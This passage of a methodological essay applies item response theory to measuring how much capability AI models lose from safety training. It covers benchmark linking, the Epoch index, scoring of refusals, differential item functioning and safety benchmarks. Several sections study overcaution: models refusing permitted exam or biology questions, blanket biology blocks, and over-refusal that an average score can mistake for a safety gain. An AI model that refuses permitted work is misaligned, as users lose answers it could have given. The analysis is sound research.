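The conversion is A = 2B + 1. An ability of 0.6 on B is 2.2 on A, and 0.4 is 1.8. The second developer's loss of 0.2 becomes 0.4 on scale A, which is more than the first developer's 0.3. The intercept doesn't affect the loss because it is added to both abilities. If the item response model has discrimination parameters, the analyst must also divide those on B by 2 so that the predicted chances of success stay the same.

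These invented anchors agree perfectly, but real ones won't. If the estimated difficulty of the fourth item on B were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the slope would fall to 1.78 and the converted loss to 0.36. With only four anchors, one imprecise difficulty can change the loss by 10%. It helps to use more anchors and to choose ones that cover a wide range of difficulty, because the slope depends on their spread. An item that has become easier for some models for reasons unrelated to ability makes a poor anchor.

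### Keep old parameters fixed as benchmarks are added

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) tested fixed-parameter calibration on language models in *Growing Pains* by adding datasets one at a time to two suites. One suite had six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard and results from 395 models. The other had the 57 subjects of MMLU and results from 428 models. They used a two-parameter item response model with several abilities per AI model.

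In one study, researchers estimated the parameters of each new dataset's items while leaving unchanged those of the anchors, the items kept from earlier datasets. They then grouped similar new items and kept one from each group as a new anchor. A new AI model only had to answer the anchors from all the datasets, and the item response model predicted its score on the full datasets. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2–3 points on average. For the six leaderboard datasets, a model answered 600 items instead of 28,859.

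The main alternatives were a joint refit after every addition and simple accuracy on randomly chosen items. This table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and full scores:

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 items | Leaderboard, 100 | Leaderboard, 200 | MMLU, 10 items | MMLU, 25 | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
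| Joint refit | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameters | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Fixing the old parameters performs almost as well as refitting everything, and its prediction error stayed stable as the suite grew. The advantage over random items is smaller, and on MMLU, random items gave slightly better rankings with 25 or 50 items per subject.

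Habba and colleagues also found that choosing the most discriminating items as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing a representative set. On the leaderboard suite, calibration became reliable only with about 100 reference models.

An average error of 2–3 points is too large for measuring a two-point capability loss. Some of the error would cancel because the baseline and the safety-trained model would answer the same anchors. But if 10% of answers changed between the two models, 100 anchors would still give a paired standard error of 3.2 points. The predictions also depend on how skills correlate in the reference models, and a safety method may change those correlations. Fixed parameters are better suited to keeping results from different years on one scale than to replacing a full test of the two models.

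Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, so their experiment did not reflect the usual case, in which later benchmarks are harder and later models stronger. In that case, new models may get nearly all the old anchors right, which leaves little information for linking the benchmarks.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Item-level answers are often unavailable, especially for older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore links whole benchmarks using only their average scores:

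expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard items has a shallow slope. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links between them.

The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Every model had at least four scores. The study fitted the parameters by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. It set the scale's origin and unit by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

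The model rankings broadly matched users' experience. Estimated capability also predicted the length of software tasks that models could complete, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA-Diamond alone. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had a higher R² of 0.97, but for only about ten models. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula reproduced the scores with an average R² of 0.71.

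These checks suggest that the scale captures large differences between models. They provide little evidence about whether it can measure a small loss caused by a safety method, because a benchmark's quirks matter more when the difference is small. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a photo was taken.

Using whole-benchmark scores has other drawbacks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the answers are the same. The study also combined scores from different sources, often with different prompts or tools, and kept the highest when a model had several. If a safety-trained model has been run in more settings than its baseline, taking the highest score can hide part of its drop in performance. Very new benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because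 few models have scored well enough on them to locate the midpoint of the curve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The index fixes its origin and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, just as the Rosetta Stone study uses WinoGrande to fix them.

For example, the two scales can be linked through two models they share, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Their capabilities are 1.81 and 2.65 in the Rosetta Stone study, and 130 and 149.6 in the early version of the index. One Rosetta Stone unit therefore equals (149.6 − 130) / (2.65 − 1.81), or about 23 index points. This link puts GPT-4.5 at 136.5, the same as its published value, and the original GPT-4 at 125.1, compared with 125.7. It puts o3 at 146.4, about two points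 above its published 144.3. General agreement is expected because the two fits share much of their data, but the error for o3 is still larger than many plausible capability losses from safety measures.

A benchmark's slope determines how many index points a drop in score corresponds to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Near a score of 50%, a two-point drop corresponds to 1.0 index points on WeirdML and 0.4 on ARC-AGI. For comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

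Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. This claim that the index is an interval scale depends on the S-shaped formula being right. The *FAQ* also warns that a model's index value can shift when Epoch AI adds new data, even if its benchmark scores stay the same. A capability loss in index points should therefore be calculated within a single version of the index.

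In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every parameter. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The two reference models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. This matters more for models far outside the range from 130 to 150. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

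The new method also involves arbitrary choices. A perfect score would imply unlimited capability, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the index. On a 200-item test, making one error instead of none lowers a model's score from 99.9% to 99.5%, a drop of 1.6 logits. With a limit of 99.5%, the drop would be zero.

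A small capability loss from safety training is best measured as a paired drop on each benchmark, then converted to index points with the published slopes held fixed. Adding the baseline and its safety-trained version to the index as two ordinary models would give a much noisier estimate. Suppose both models score near 50% on ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. A two-point drop on all ten would lower the index by 0.8 points. Epoch AI's prior for the noise in a typical benchmark centres on ten points of score, which would give each model a standard error of about 1.3 index points and the difference between them a standard error of about 1.8. Much of that noise comes from a model's particular strengths, which its safety-trained version probably shares, but a fit that treats the models as unrelated can't cancel it.

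### One capability or several

Lee's separate indices for maths and software engineering, like CAISI's separate cyber scale, show differences that are lost in a single overall score. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall and has a record 170 in maths, but it scores 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

A September 2026 extension of the Epoch index estimates four abilities for each model: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores better than a version that estimates a single ability. But only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have scores, and the average model has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities.

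One added assumption is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but it would bias the estimated capability loss towards zero if the safety-trained model entered the data as a new release. Also, no frontier model has been run on the tests that most clearly define the older question-answering scale, so those models' positions on it come mostly from the assumptions. For comparing safety methods, separate tests of each skill are more trustworthy than four abilities estimated from six scores.

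### How uncertain real links are

Many of the benchmarks that people want to compare are linked by only a few shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) tested two such links as part of an audit of evidence on AI progress. One connects two versions of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success.

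Seven models had results on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a safety method that halves a model's horizon on version 1.0 would reduce its horizon on version 1.1 to about 43% of the original length (38% to 49% across the interval). Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275.

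The second link connects MMLU with MMLU-Pro through six models, and its slope depends heavily on how the analyst transforms the scores. Take a baseline that scores 90% on MMLU and 75% on MMLU-Pro, and suppose that safety training lowers the MMLU score to 88%. The last column gives the equivalent loss on MMLU-Pro under each of Costa's slopes:

| Transformation of scores | Slope | Equivalent loss on MMLU-Pro |
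|---|---|---|
| None | 1.312 | 2.6 points |
| Logarithm | 1.984 | 3.3 points |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 | 3.7 points |
| Log-odds | 0.976 | 3.9 points |

The largest converted loss is 50% larger than the smallest. Log-odds and probit have the advantage of accounting for the limits of 0% and 100%, but Costa notes that this doesn't make either one uniquely correct. Because MMLU-Pro changes what the test requires, Costa calls the comparison a stress test and doesn't claim to equate the two benchmarks.

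The log-odds slope looks close to 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. With so few models, both links reach 80% power only when the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would require 23 shared models for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link. These estimates assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the current data. Choosing models from across the whole score range could reduce the number needed.

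Costa's slopes come from ordinary regression, which treats the old scores as exact. This makes them predictions in Moses's sense, and noise in the old scores pulls the slopes towards zero. The effect is probably small here, because the reported intervals imply correlations of about 0.99.

### How linking error affects a capability cost

In the worked link, the second developer's cost of 0.2 on scale B became 0.4 on scale A. Suppose the original cost has a standard error of 0.05 and the slope of 2 has a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the converted cost is approximately:

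√[(2 × 0.05)² + (0.2 × 0.2)²] = √(0.0100 + 0.0016) = 0.108

With an exact link it would be 0.100, so uncertainty in the slope adds little. Any error in the intercept cancels, because the baseline and the safety-trained model were scored on the same benchmark. If both developers had used benchmark B, they could rank their methods without the link, since any positive slope would keep the capability losses in the same order.

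The two developers used different benchmarks, so their costs must be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. After conversion, the first method's cost is 0.1 lower than the second's. If the first developer's cost of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.1, this difference has a standard error of 0.15, and its 95% interval runs from 0.19 in favour of the second method to 0.39 in favour of the first. Linking reversed the apparent order of the two methods, but the data don't show which has the lower cost.

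Linking error does much more damage if the baseline and the safety-trained model took different tests, for instance because a benchmark was revised between the two evaluations. On the three-block benchmark, the 0.13-logit loss had a paired standard error of 0.12. Suppose the safety-trained model instead took a new version of equal precision, connected to the old one by five anchors. If 69 different models calibrated each version, each anchor difficulty would have a standard error of at least 0.24 logits. The shift between the versions would then be uncertain by at least:

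√[(0.24² + 0.24²) / 5] = 0.15

Combining this with the errors in the two abilities gives √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.26 logits, more than twice the paired standard error. Using 20 anchors would reduce the total to about 0.22. Even a perfect link would leave 0.21, because the models answered different items and their shared mistakes no longer cancel. Rerunning the baseline on the new version removes the linking error and restores the pairing, so it is usually a better use of the evaluation budget.

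## Check that the safety method did not change what the test measures

Even when both models answer the same items, a common ability scale assumes that an item is equally hard for any two models of equal ability. A safety method can break this assumption by changing how a model responds without changing what it can solve. A model trained to refuse help with weapons may also decline an exam question about viruses. A model trained to admit uncertainty may write "I don't know" where it used to make a good guess. Safety training can also change the format of answers so that an automatic grader misses them. In each case the score falls, and an item response model fitted only to right and wrong answers will estimate a lower ability.

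Shorter reasoning is harder to classify as a loss of capability. If a safety-trained model stops reasoning after a few steps, it will fail mostly on long problems. This is a real loss for people using the model at normal settings, but if a prompt to reason for longer restores the correct answers, the model can still solve those problems.

### A drop of 2.0 points or a gain of 0.6

Suppose a baseline answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly and its safety-trained version answers 880 correctly. The safety-trained model refuses 26 items that the baseline got right and correctly answers 6 that the baseline got wrong. Its score falls by 2.0 percentage points, or 0.20 logits if all items are equally hard.

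If the model could have answered all 26 refused items correctly, it would have scored 906, a gain of 0.6 points. If it could have answered none of them correctly, the whole two-point loss is real. The change in what the model can solve is therefore between −2.0 and +0.6 points.

With 32 changed answers, a paired test gives a standard error of 0.56 points and a 95% interval for the loss of 0.9 to 3.1 points. The drop in score is statistically significant, but this doesn't settle whether ability fell, and ability may have risen.

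The range also depends on which items the model refused. If it had refused another ten that the baseline got wrong, it might have solved those too, and the upper end would rise to +1.6.

### How to score a refusal

The same answers give different results under different rules. The last row assumes that the evaluator asks the 26 refused questions again and gets 18 right answers.

| Rule | Baseline | Safety-trained model | Change |
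|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 90.0% | 88.0% | −2.0 |
| Drop refused items for the safety-trained model only | 90.0% | 90.3% | +0.3 |
| Drop refused items for both models | 89.7% | 90.3% | +0.6 |
| Ask the refused questions again | 90.0% | 89.8% | −0.2 |

Counting refusals as wrong understates ability unless the model would have failed every item it refused. Dropping the refused items tends to overstate ability if the model would have failed most of them. Dropping them for only one model also means that the two models are scored on different items.

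In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced both biases in the same models. They gave five models short factual questions under system prompts that encouraged more or less caution. In all five, the most cautious prompt lowered accuracy across all questions and raised accuracy on the questions the model attempted. The models had not changed, so neither figure was a stable measure of what they knew.

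An item response model can instead treat refusals as missing data and adjust for the difficulty of the items that the tested model did answer. This was the right treatment for older models that were never tested on the newer LiveCodeBench problems. But refusals come from the model's own behaviour, so treating them as missing is safe only if, at a given ability and difficulty, the model is no more likely to refuse an item it would have failed than one it would have passed. A filter that reacts to biological terms may come close to meeting this condition. "I don't know" answers usually won't, because a well-calibrated model gives them when it is likely to be wrong.

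Educational testers have the same problem with blank answers. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) estimates test-takers' tendency to leave blanks alongside their ability and allows the two to be correlated. In its simulations, this recovered the true parameters better than deleting incomplete records. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that the chance of answering depended on ability for a set of mostly mathematical items, but only weakly for logic and verbal items. It concluded that penalising blanks was reasonable for the mostly mathematical set. A single rule for blanks may therefore not suit a whole benchmark.

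A third approach gives refusals a response category of their own. In the nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock proposed in 1972, each category has a slope and an intercept:

P(category) = exp(slope × ability + intercept) / sum of the same term over all categories

The categories here would be right, wrong and refused. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) also describes tree models, which treat an answer as the result of a sequence of decisions, such as whether to respond and then what to say. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applied such a two-stage model to language models, using political statements rather than capability items. One item response model estimated how readily each language model declined to answer, and another modeled the opinions it gave.

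If refusals are scored as a separate category, the resulting bias depends on the models used for calibration. If the more capable models refuse more often, the fit will count a refusal as evidence of high ability, and a safety-trained model will get a higher ability score for refusing. This could easily happen, since Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, found that the more capable models often refused manipulative tasks.

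They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models and scored each refusal as zero. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. A comparison with rankings that excluded refusals showed that agreement was about a quarter lower because models refused some tasks but not others. Five of the seven academic studies they adapted didn't mention refusals.

Asking again is usually the best way to narrow the range. Pan and colleagues rerun only the refused questions, with a system prompt that removes the option to abstain. On a four-option test, a model that knew none of the 26 answers would still get six or seven right by chance, so the evaluator should correct for guessing. A new prompt can't switch off a filter outside the model, so to measure the model's ability, the developer has to run it without the filter.

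### When a refusal is a real cost

A refusal can leave a user without an answer that the model could have given. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) that block flagged questions or pass them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI measured its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond as 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The underlying model's knowledge of science was the same in both cases, but for a user without the fallback, accuracy would have been almost 38 percentage points lower.

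Developers sometimes accept this loss of usefulness deliberately. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users lost less of the model's usefulness because the filter improved.

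When a fallback model handles some of the tasks, the score depends on how its successes are counted. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on 262 tasks from the SRE Bench benchmark, 195 of which involved a fallback. The score was 22.90% (60 passes) with the fallback's successes included and 10.69% (28 passes) with them counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks that involved no fallback, or 42%. None of the three percentages is a clean estimate of its ability, because those 67 tasks may have been easier than the rest.

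Refusal rates also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that the model refused 49.3% of the time on SpatialBench-Verified with one harness and 16.8% with another. An evaluator measuring what users lose should therefore test the harness those users have, count refusals as failures, and say whether a fallback was available. Estimating how much ability the model lost requires a separate score, and both scores should be reported with the number of refusals. Measuring the safety gain includes checking whether the refusals were appropriate.

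### Differential item functioning

Refusals are visible in the answers, but other changes may not be. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the case in which two models of equal ability have different chances on the same item. Formally, an item has DIF between groups A and B if, at some level of ability:

P(correct | ability, group A) ≠ P(correct | ability, group B)

A simple test adds one term to the item response model:

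log-odds of a right answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty) + shift × group

Here the group is 0 for baselines and 1 for safety-trained models, and a shift of zero means no DIF. If an item has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a shift of −1, a baseline of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, while a safety-trained model of the same ability has a 50% chance. If the shift varies with ability, the formula needs another term.

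A difference in average scores isn't enough to show DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that closed models passed 77.6% of items on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, while open-weight models passed 50.7%. Its DIF analysis compares the models only after matching them on estimated ability.

The usual test has four steps:

1. Estimate every model's ability from a set of anchors, which at first may be all the items.
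2. Estimate each item's shift and standard error at matched ability, and correct for the number of items tested.
3. Purify the anchors by removing the items that show DIF.
4. Estimate ability again from the remaining anchors, retest all the items, and repeat until the list of flagged items settles.

Purification matters because affected items distort the matching. Suppose safety training shifts 200 of 1,000 equally informative items by −1 logit and has no other effect. Matching on all 1,000 makes ability look about 0.2 logits lower. The affected items then seem to have shifted by only −0.8, and the other 800 seem 0.2 logits easier. Removing the 200 affected items from the anchors eliminates the apparent ability loss and shows the full shift of −1.

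The DIF test cannot detect a change that affects every item equally. If safety training makes a model slightly more cautious about everything and shifts every item by −0.2 logits, the right and wrong answers look exactly as they would after a 0.2-logit loss of ability, and the model passes. A DIF flag also doesn't show why an item changed. The model may have refused a flagged chemistry item, or it may have become worse at chemistry, in which case deleting the item would hide a real loss.

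### Three studies of items that favour some models

Three studies from late 2026 suggest that test items often behave differently across models or conditions. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), using answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks.

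They divided the models' publishers into two halves. In one half, they adjusted for a model's profile of abilities, purified the anchors over three rounds, and kept the 50% of items with the least DIF within each topic and difficulty band. They scored the other half's models on those items, then swapped the halves. As a control, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one point:

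| Benchmark | Close pairs | Order reversed on low-DIF items | Order reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full and low-DIF versions. But on four benchmarks, removing high-DIF items reversed many close pairs that random removal did not. Adjusting for ability in another way reduced this excess over random removal from 17–29 points to 8–23 points.

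A baseline and its safety-trained version belong to the same family, so the within-family results are more relevant to measuring capability loss. Within families, the excess was about ten points on the same four benchmarks. But those pairs came from different publishers and probably had less in common than a baseline and a model trained directly from it. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF items make a better test, but their result is a reason to check whether a one-point loss would still be a loss on another reasonable selection of items.

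In November, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* kept the models the same and changed the items. It gave 102 models 250 MGSM maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. It used the most stable quarter of items as anchors and tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in translation than the overall shift for that language would predict. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, an average of 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. The average shift was 1.14 logits for the maths items and 1.50 for the MMLU items.

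With about 100 models, sampling error alone would produce an average shift of at least 0.2 logits, so it explains only a small part of the observed shift. Item difficulty was much more stable across languages than item discrimination was, which supports using a simple statistical model for such tests.

The third study, also from November, concerns answer formats. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH items. Their item response model places models and items on a two-dimensional map:

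log-odds of a right answer = overall performance + item easiness − distance on the map

Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. In Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while another did the reverse. Safety training that made a model more likely to answer "No" could therefore raise or lower its score, depending on the answer key.

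Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from such tendencies. The total scores of a small Phi model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other was wrong. When the researchers excluded the estimated effect of these tendencies, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

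The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues scored answers both by option label, such as "B", and by the option's text. Adjusting the label-based scores for label effects lowered their rank correlation with the text-based scores from 0.98 to 0.88. If a safety method may have changed the answer format, scoring the answers in more than one way checks for this more directly than statistical adjustment does.

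### What a before-and-after test needs

None of the three studies compares models before and after safety training. Zheng and Yang's data might make a first comparison possible, because it includes models whose names mark them as preference-tuned or "uncensored", which one of their robustness checks removes. Someone could pair these models with their originals, although many will differ in other training too.

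A proper test needs item-level answers from both models, with separate codes for wrong, refused, unreadable and cut-off responses. A simple first check is to count the items that only one model answers at all. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this for Chinese and English versions of questionnaires, using a McNemar-type test. It notes that this doesn't measure differential item functioning (DIF), because it doesn't adjust for an underlying trait. In the 1,000-item example, 26 items went from answered to refused and none went the other way, which would almost never happen by chance.

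Testing items individually takes many more answers. If the baseline model has an even chance of answering an item correctly, detecting a one-logit shift with 80% power takes roughly 70 answers from each model. A strict correction for testing 1,000 items raises this to about 220. Testing for a shift in groups of items named in advance, such as biology, security and everything else, takes fewer answers.

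The anchors should be items that the safety method has no obvious reason to affect, which for a biology filter might be algebra problems. The developer still has to assume that the method leaves these items unaffected. If training also harmed algebra, the test would understate the loss elsewhere. As with any measurement of capability loss, the developer also needs several training runs with and without the safety method. Claims about the method in general require more than one starting model.

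### When one skill pays the whole cost

Suppose a benchmark has ten skills with 100 items each, and the baseline scores 90% on all of them. A safety method lowers chemistry to 70% and leaves the other nine unchanged. The total falls to 88%, as it would if every skill had lost two points. The overall loss is 0.20 logits, but the chemistry loss is 1.35.

A DIF test with the other nine skills as anchors would show no loss of general ability and a shift of −1.35 logits on the chemistry items. The purpose of the test determines whether that shift is a fault in the test or a loss of capability. If the model has lost chemistry knowledge and chemistry is part of the skill the test is meant to measure, the analyst should keep the items and report the loss.

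Safeguards on deployed models have also lowered scores more on some tests than on others. In Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos 5 and the safeguarded Fable 5 both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and differed by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. On that test, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had a refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over. If the whole 3.7-point gap came from those trials, the safeguards lowered their success rate by about 18 points.

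Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that after Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier, Fable 5's score on the software benchmark APEX-SWE fell by roughly ten points to 54.8%, while its results on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged. An average over both kinds of work would understate the drop for programmers and overstate it for other users.

Separate scores for each skill reveal such differences, but they are noisier. If 10% of answers change, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point on 1,000 items and 3.2 points on 100. The ten-skill benchmark would clearly show a 20-point loss in chemistry but would usually miss a 4-point loss. An evaluator who expects damage in a particular skill therefore needs more items that test it. The four-ability version of the Epoch index cannot replace those items because it has too few scores per model.

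## Measure the safety gain on its own scale

Measuring a tradeoff requires measuring the safety gain as well as the capability loss. Like a capability benchmark, a safety benchmark is a set of items with a marking rule, so its scores can also have ceilings, noise and uneven difficulty. The three invented cases need different evidence of a gain. Refusal training should reduce harmful answers, calibration training should make stated confidence more accurate, and an interpretable design should make the model easier to inspect, for instance by shrinking the circuit (the part of the network) that explains a behaviour.

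### Safety is more than one trait

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether a single number can describe how safe a model is. It used answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are truthful.

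The researchers fitted a two-parameter model with priors to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability scores. They then ran factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations, on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69% but fell short of the usual standard of fit, and three explained 77% and met it. The researchers named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness was only 0.01, so a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the other.

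The over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, turned out to measure refusal strictness in reverse. A higher score means better behaviour on every benchmark, but OR-Bench-Hard correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This is a pattern across existing models, and a new safety method may be able to avoid it.

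The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Another criterion favoured two factors, and the researchers regard only "at least two" as robust. The factors also match how the study marked the answers. It used language models to mark all four benchmarks in the refusal group and a search for set phrases to mark both in the contextual-harm group. AdvBench fell in the contextual-harm group, although it tests refusal of harmful requests and might have been expected to join HarmBench. The third factor may therefore partly reflect the marking method.

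### How an average hides a trade

Suppose a baseline refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones. One safety method simply makes it more cautious, while another makes it better at telling the two kinds of request apart:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Sum of the two log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 90% | 85% | 3.58 |
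| More cautious | 90% | 80% | 85% | 3.58 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 90% | 88% | 89% | 4.19 |

The cautious model has the same average as the baseline, although its two scores moved ten points in opposite directions. If the safety suite had two benchmarks for harm refusal and one for over-refusal, the average would rise from 83.3% to 86.7%, and extra caution would look like a safety gain.

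The last column shows how the two methods differ. If a model refuses whenever a request seems harmful enough, lowering its threshold for refusal raises one log-odds and reduces the other by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. The sum rises only when the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This assumes the logistic curve is roughly right, so an evaluator should also report the two percentages.

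Reversing one score can make an average more consistent without making it a measure of safety. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without reversing any scores, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.96 when OR-Bench-Hard was reversed. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would rank first.

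### Ceilings and overlap with capability

A smaller study shows how widely models can differ even when their safety scores are all near the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models per benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 95.7% on this set gives 43 unsafe answers, while one that scores 99.9% gives one.

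The top of that range is imprecise, since a model with one failure in 1,000 could easily have had none or three. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduce every answer to safe or unsafe, so a method that makes harmful answers less severe may show no gain. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and the three-factor result supports this.

One of the benchmarks, WMDP (Bio), consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and correct answers count as unsafe. A method that makes a model worse at biology will therefore show a safety gain on WMDP and a capability loss on an ordinary biology test, though both results may come from the same lost knowledge.

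Safety scores can also partly measure capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a more capable model can look like a safety advance. Canale's later experiments fit this pattern for one trait, truthfulness, since larger Qwen2.5 models gave fewer false answers before any correction. But refusal strictness and truthfulness hardly correlate with each other, so they can't both track capability closely. Comparing against a baseline of the same size and training budget removes most of the overlap between safety and capability scores from a tradeoff estimate.

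### When more is not better

Refusal strictness is a tendency, and a model can have too much or too little of it. Item response models for ability can't represent this, because they assume that more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore propose a model for propensities, their word for such tendencies. Each item has a lower and an upper limit, and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity lies between them:

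P(success) = A / [(1 + exp(−a × (propensity − lower limit))) × (1 + exp(−a × (upper limit − propensity)))]

The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The steepness a increases for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near one half at each limit. With limits of −2 and 2 and a basic steepness of 1, the chance is 100% at a propensity of 0, 90% at 1, 54% at 2 and 17% at 3. A shift from 1 to −1 leaves the chance of success on this item at 90%, while a shift of the same size from 1 to 3 reduces it to 17%.

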